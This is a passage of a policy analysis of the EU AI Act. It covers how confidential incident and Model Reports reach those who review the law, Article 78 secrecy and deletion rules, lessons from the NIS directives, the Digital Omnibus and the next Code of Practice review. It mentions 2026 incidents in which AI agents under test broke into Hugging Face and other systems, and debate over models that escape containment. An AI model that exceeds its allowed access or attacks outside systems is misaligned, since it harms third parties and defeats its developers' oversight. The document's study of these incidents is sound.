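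The Commission and the AI Board have already declared the Code adequate, so they would first have to reverse that decision. The Digital Omnibus also removed an easier option, the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, as Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts shows. The Act still requires regular evaluations of whether codes achieve their objectives, and those evaluations are now the most likely occasion for finding the Code inadequate.

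### What the scheduled reviews must consider

*Article 112* of the Act requires the European Commission to review parts of the law at set dates. The Digital Omnibus did not change those dates.

| Deadline | Subject of the review |
|---|---|
| Every year | The list of high-risk uses and the list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Headings in the list of high-risk uses, transparency duties for AI systems, and how well supervision works |
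| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Standards for developing general-purpose models with less energy |
| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including whether enforcement needs a separate EU agency |
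| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement during the first years |

None of these reviews has to draw on incident reports or Model Reports. The review of supervision must pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines that member states have imposed, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. All of these concern AI systems more than the largest models. Only the review of energy standards mentions general-purpose models by name. The review of the AI Office comes closest, but it covers the Office's powers and budget, not what the Office has learned.

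The Commission may still use the record. Article 112 requires it to consider the findings of the AI Board, Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources", and to propose amendments whenever necessary, so it doesn't have to wait for a deadline. But it would not breach the article by ignoring several years of incident reports in its 2029 review.

The legislators made this connection elsewhere in the Act. Under Article 57, national authorities must set up regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which a company can try out an AI system before selling it. Every year they must report on the results, including incidents, lessons learned and, where relevant, possible revisions of the Act. They must publish the report or an abstract of it, and the Commission must take it into account where appropriate. The Act therefore provides a way for news of a mishap in a small firm's sandbox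 to reach the people who revise the law, but not for news of a break-in by the most capable models in the world. The legislators could easily have copied the sandbox rule into Article 55.

The 2028 reviews will also come too early for a useful comparison with incident reports on high-risk AI systems. The duty to file those reports starts so late that, by the deadline, the Commission will have at most eight months of reports on uses such as recruitment, and none on AI in regulated products.

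### Who may see the record

Article 55(3) applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to everything that providers submit about systemic risk. The Commission must protect trade secrets, investigations, court proceedings and public security. It may circulate warnings and exchange information with member states. Article 78 gives members of Parliament and independent scientists no right to see a report, although Parliament would have to vote on any amendment that the reports might justify.

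Article 78 also tells authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Deletion could damage the record more than secrecy does. If officials obtain test results only to check whether one company complied in 2027, they may have to delete them when that check ends, two years before the general review. The company would keep its own copies for longer, but officials would need a new reason to request them. The Commission could avoid much of this problem by stating, when it collects information, that it also needs the information to review the rules. A court might accept that purpose, since the Act requires the reviews.

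Article 78 does not seem to forbid publishing totals. The Office could announce, for example, that it received 14 incident reports in a year and that nine concerned cyberattacks, without revealing a trade secret. Only about ten companies have advanced models, so a narrow category might identify one of them, especially after a well-known incident. Broad categories and yearly figures would reduce that risk. Such totals would be crude, but Parliament could use them to see whether the problem was growing, and researchers could ask why some companies' reports never appeared.

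The Commission does not seem to have announced regular incident totals. According to Uuk, the AI Office on 16 November gave the Advisory Forum, a body of commercial and non-commercial members that advises on the Act, a survey of technological developments that covered incidents. The AI Board heard a similar survey two days later. So the Office is already summarising what it knows for people outside it. It is unclear whether the surveys used confidential reports or only press coverage, and any figures in them do not seem to be public.

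The Commission could also publish findings in its own documents. It must publish its assessment of whether the Code is adequate, and a good assessment would include how many companies reported late or left out required items. Fines and orders are a less certain source of findings. The Digital Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions against AI systems it supervises directly, with the company's name and any penalty. For fines on model providers, Article 101 requires only that the Commission inform the AI Board "as appropriate". The public could therefore be entitled to read a decision about a company's chatbot but not one about the model it runs on. The Commission would probably announce a large fine anyway, though perhaps without much of the evidence.

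Totals would reveal little about the judgements behind companies' safety claims. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes a public taxonomy of the choices providers make, such as what they count as safe, which evaluations they treat as conclusive and when they stop testing. It would make the choices visible without prescribing them. She writes that nobody compels providers to disclose these as decisions. That is true of public disclosure but somewhat too strong for signatories of the Code, who must justify in the Model Report why they accept a model's risks and keep track of their main decisions. A shared list of choices would also help the Office publish useful summaries, for example that four of ten companies stop testing for a risk once a model fails a single benchmark.

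### Sharing with other countries

Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries if the exchange is necessary, follows the relevant international and trade agreements, and is covered by a confidentiality arrangement that gives adequate protection. No such arrangement for AI incident reports seems to be public.

Arnold and Llerena argue that most of the work on a report is done once the company has written it, so a government that locks the report away loses most of the benefit of that work. They want American officials to receive what the AI Office learns, and they describe Britain's AI Security Institute as a trusted source of expertise. But the article refers to "regulatory authorities". The British institute tests models but has no rules to enforce, as the Code's chairs pointed out when they praised its recruitment,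 so it may not qualify, although few public bodies could make better use of the material. The United States has no federal regulator for advanced models either, and it is doubtful that a Californian state office would count as the authority of a third country.

Political agreement would also be needed. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported in November that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Virkkunen said the Commission was pursuing this through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to recur. In October she told reporters she was convinced that countries unwilling to regulate AI would soon change their minds, because a lack of safeguards risked very serious incidents (TVN24). She may well be right that accidents will persuade governments,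 but a confidential report to the EU will not help persuade the US government unless American officials can read it.

### What happened after the first NIS directive

The EU has already tried a similar approach in cybersecurity. The first NIS directive (Directive (EU) 2016/1148, on the security of network and information systems) required operators of essential services, such as energy suppliers, banks and hospitals, to report serious incidents to national authorities "without undue delay", a phrase Article 55 also uses. Member states had to apply the directive from May 2018. Each then sent a yearly summary of the number and nature of the notifications to a group that included the national authorities and the Commission.

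In December 2020 the Commission proposed a stricter replacement, NIS2, together with an impact assessment and an evaluation of the first directive. In its summary of the main findings in the proposal, the Commission described incident reporting largely as a problem. The first directive had left member states too much freedom to decide what companies must report, so the same company could face different rules in different countries. National authorities were reluctant to impose penalties. Member states did not share information systematically, which left the EU without a good common picture of the threats. The first directive also covered too few sectors.

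These findings shaped the new law, NIS2, which covers many more companies and sets common deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification and a month for a final report. Member states must send the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, anonymised totals every three months, including reported near misses. ENISA also reports to the European Parliament on the state of cybersecurity every two years.

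The contents of the incident reports seem to have mattered much less than the way reporting worked. The Commission based its case mainly on consultations, surveys and interviews with authorities and companies, which showed that the system was uneven, rather than on new findings from the notifications about how attacks happen. The first directive led to stronger rules mostly because officials learned from running the scheme that it was weak. This gives some support to Casper and colleagues' case for adopting process rules early, but less to the expectation that the reports themselves will settle arguments.

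Reports on AI models go to one office, so national differences cannot spoil them as they did under the NIS directive. But the NIS directive required the Commission to consider reports from the bodies that coordinated national authorities when it reviewed the law, while Article 112 of the AI Act does not mention what the AI Office receives from providers. The NIS directive also provided for a yearly summary from the start, and the AI Act has no equivalent for incidents with models.

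More than six years passed between May 2018, when the first NIS duties applied, and October 2024, when member states had to apply the stricter duties of NIS2. An amendment to the AI Act could take effect sooner because it would not need 27 national laws. But Parliament and the Council took two years to adopt NIS2 after the Commission proposed it. If they took as long over a proposal made with the general review of August 2029, the new rules would be adopted in 2031 at the earliest.

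### The Digital Omnibus and the incidents of 2026

The EU can amend the AI Act quickly and without waiting for an Article 112 review, as it did with the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law less than eight months later. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the system. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the simplification measures as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

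It is tempting to contrast this relaxation with the break-ins of the same summer, but the dates make the contrast weaker than it looks.

| Date in 2026 | The Digital Omnibus | The incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Parliament approves it | |
| 29 June | The Council approves it | |
| 8 July | Parliament and the Council sign it | |
| 11–13 July | | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role |
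| 24 July | The EU publishes it in the Official Journal | |
| 27 July | It enters into force | |
| 30 July | | Anthropic discloses three break-ins |

Legislators had finished their work on the Digital Omnibus before the attack on Hugging Face began (Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives the date of publication). Some of Anthropic's faulty tests dated back to April, while Parliament and the Council were still considering the law, but nobody outside the company seems to have known about them. So the Omnibus does not show that legislators saw the incidents and relaxed the rules anyway. It also concerned a different part of the Act and left the duties for models in place.

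The Omnibus gives some indication of which evidence moves legislators. Its second recital, in the Council's text of the law, attributes the delay to late technical standards, late preparation by national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. It also cites consultations that revealed a need for further measures. Companies can readily supply this kind of evidence because they know their compliance costs and have a reason to report them. Information about dangers reaches officials more slowly, through reports that companies write about their own failures.

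However, the same law also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. This was a stricter rule. The recitals cite the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act's adoption and describe the need for a ban as urgent. The EU moved from a visible harm to a ban within months, without depending on a confidential report from a provider. The harm was public, its victims were identifiable and hardly anyone would defend it.

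Calls to strengthen the rules on models began soon after the summer's disclosures. Sergey Lagodinsky told MLex in September that the Act would need an update if the exemption for testing really prevented it from dealing with models that escape. He thought the Act should otherwise be sufficient, but said companies may have to reduce risks before a formal launch, because the danger begins when the technology exists. The lawyer Barry Scannell went further, saying it was "quite clear" that the Act was not enough for the most advanced models. He argued partly that the AI Office cannot restrict a model's availability in the EU, which is wrong, since Article 93 gives the Commission that power. His practical point is better, that a model anyone has downloaded will remain available whatever the Commission orders.

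Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, warned of "legislative gaps" and argued that current rules leave Europeans unprotected while companies test AI models. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the rules "fully fit for purpose", according to The New Indian Express. An amendment is unlikely as long as the Commission holds that view, since only the Commission can formally propose one. Losing a court case over testing would give it a much stronger reason to act.

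Some of the same politicians want a separate liability law that would make it easier for victims to hold AI companies responsible for damage. The Commission proposed one in 2022 and dropped it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses with Benifei the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many firms between a model and its users. Parliament debated the matter in October. According to 72News' *В Европарламенте поссорились* (2026), a Russian summary of a Politico report, centre-left and Green members wanted developers to be liable for cyberattacks by their models as manufacturers are for defective goods, while centre-right members wanted less bureaucracy and more private investment. Commissioner Jozef Síkela reminded them that the earlier proposal had failed because neither the member states nor Parliament could agree on it.

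The members on both sides of that debate had heard about the same break-ins. The incidents seem to have made each side more certain of what it already wanted, as also happened in Washington in August. A fuller record might change a few minds on narrower questions, such as whether companies can contain agents during tests. It would do less to settle who should pay for the damage, because that depends on how people weigh innovation against protection.

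### Public disclosure has driven the debate so far

Nearly everything politicians and lawyers cite in these arguments came from public sources, namely Hugging Face's announcement, the developers' accounts and the press. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that the break-ins had also fuelled calls to slow AI development, including an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then proposed talks with the main developers about the pace of the technology.

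Far less is publicly known about the confidential record. Regnier said the Act was working because it had already forced companies to hand over information, but he declined to give details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the information supports his claim that the rules are sufficient or the critics' claim that they are not.

The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and OpenAI and Anthropic told it about the summer's incidents before they told the public, so someone could object that the comparison is unfair. The Commission may also open formal proceedings based on the companies' replies, which would be a public result of the confidential record. But if Hugging Face had not noticed the intruder and OpenAI had reported the attack only to the AI Office, OpenAI would have done everything anyone could claim the Act required. Lagodinsky, Benifei and Scannell would then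 have had nothing to discuss, because the Act does not require companies to report incidents to the legislators who can change the rules.

Public scrutiny also improved the evidence. Arnold and Llerena note that many of the best questions about the break-in came from academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, who discussed it online. A small team of officials reading a confidential report would have had to think of those questions alone. Public accounts favour dramatic incidents and companies that admit to them, but the Office could correct that bias by publishing enough from the confidential reports to show what the press had missed.

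### The next review of the Code

The Code is the easiest set of rules to change, and it could be the first to reflect what happened in 2026. In July 2025, the experts who chaired its safety chapter asked the Commission for a fixed process for updating it. They suggested reviewing it about every two years, so that companies could plan for changes, and taking advice from independent experts and others. The reviews could be lighter than the nine-month drafting process that produced the first version. Between reviews, the Commission could make emergency updates with immediate effect, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases".

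The Act sets no date for such a review, and Article 56 tells the AI Office only to encourage and facilitate one "as appropriate". The chairs' timetable would put it in about July 2027, a year before the first large reviews under Article 112. By then the Office should have almost two years of Model Reports and a year of answers given under threat of fines. It could use them to decide whether to add a regular count of near misses and a promise to report intrusions by models being tested.

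No emergency update seems to have followed the break-ins, although models attacking outside companies during tests would be a reasonable case for one. The Office sent requests for information instead. That was defensible while it did not know how many incidents there had been, and a hasty change might have fixed the wrong problem. The case for waiting will weaken once the Office has analysed the replies.

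Someone at the Commission must also turn the files into proposals. The chairs complained that the Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. They asked for a special unit to do this. The November surveys of capabilities and incidents suggest someone now does at least part of that work.

Companies can refuse to sign a stricter Code, as Meta refused the present one, and a signatory that dislikes a new measure could leave. If companies rejected a measure that the record showed to be necessary, the Commission could use Article 56 to find the Code inadequate without it and impose common rules on all providers. The Commission would need to publish its assessment, which would be far more convincing if it could describe what the reports had shown.
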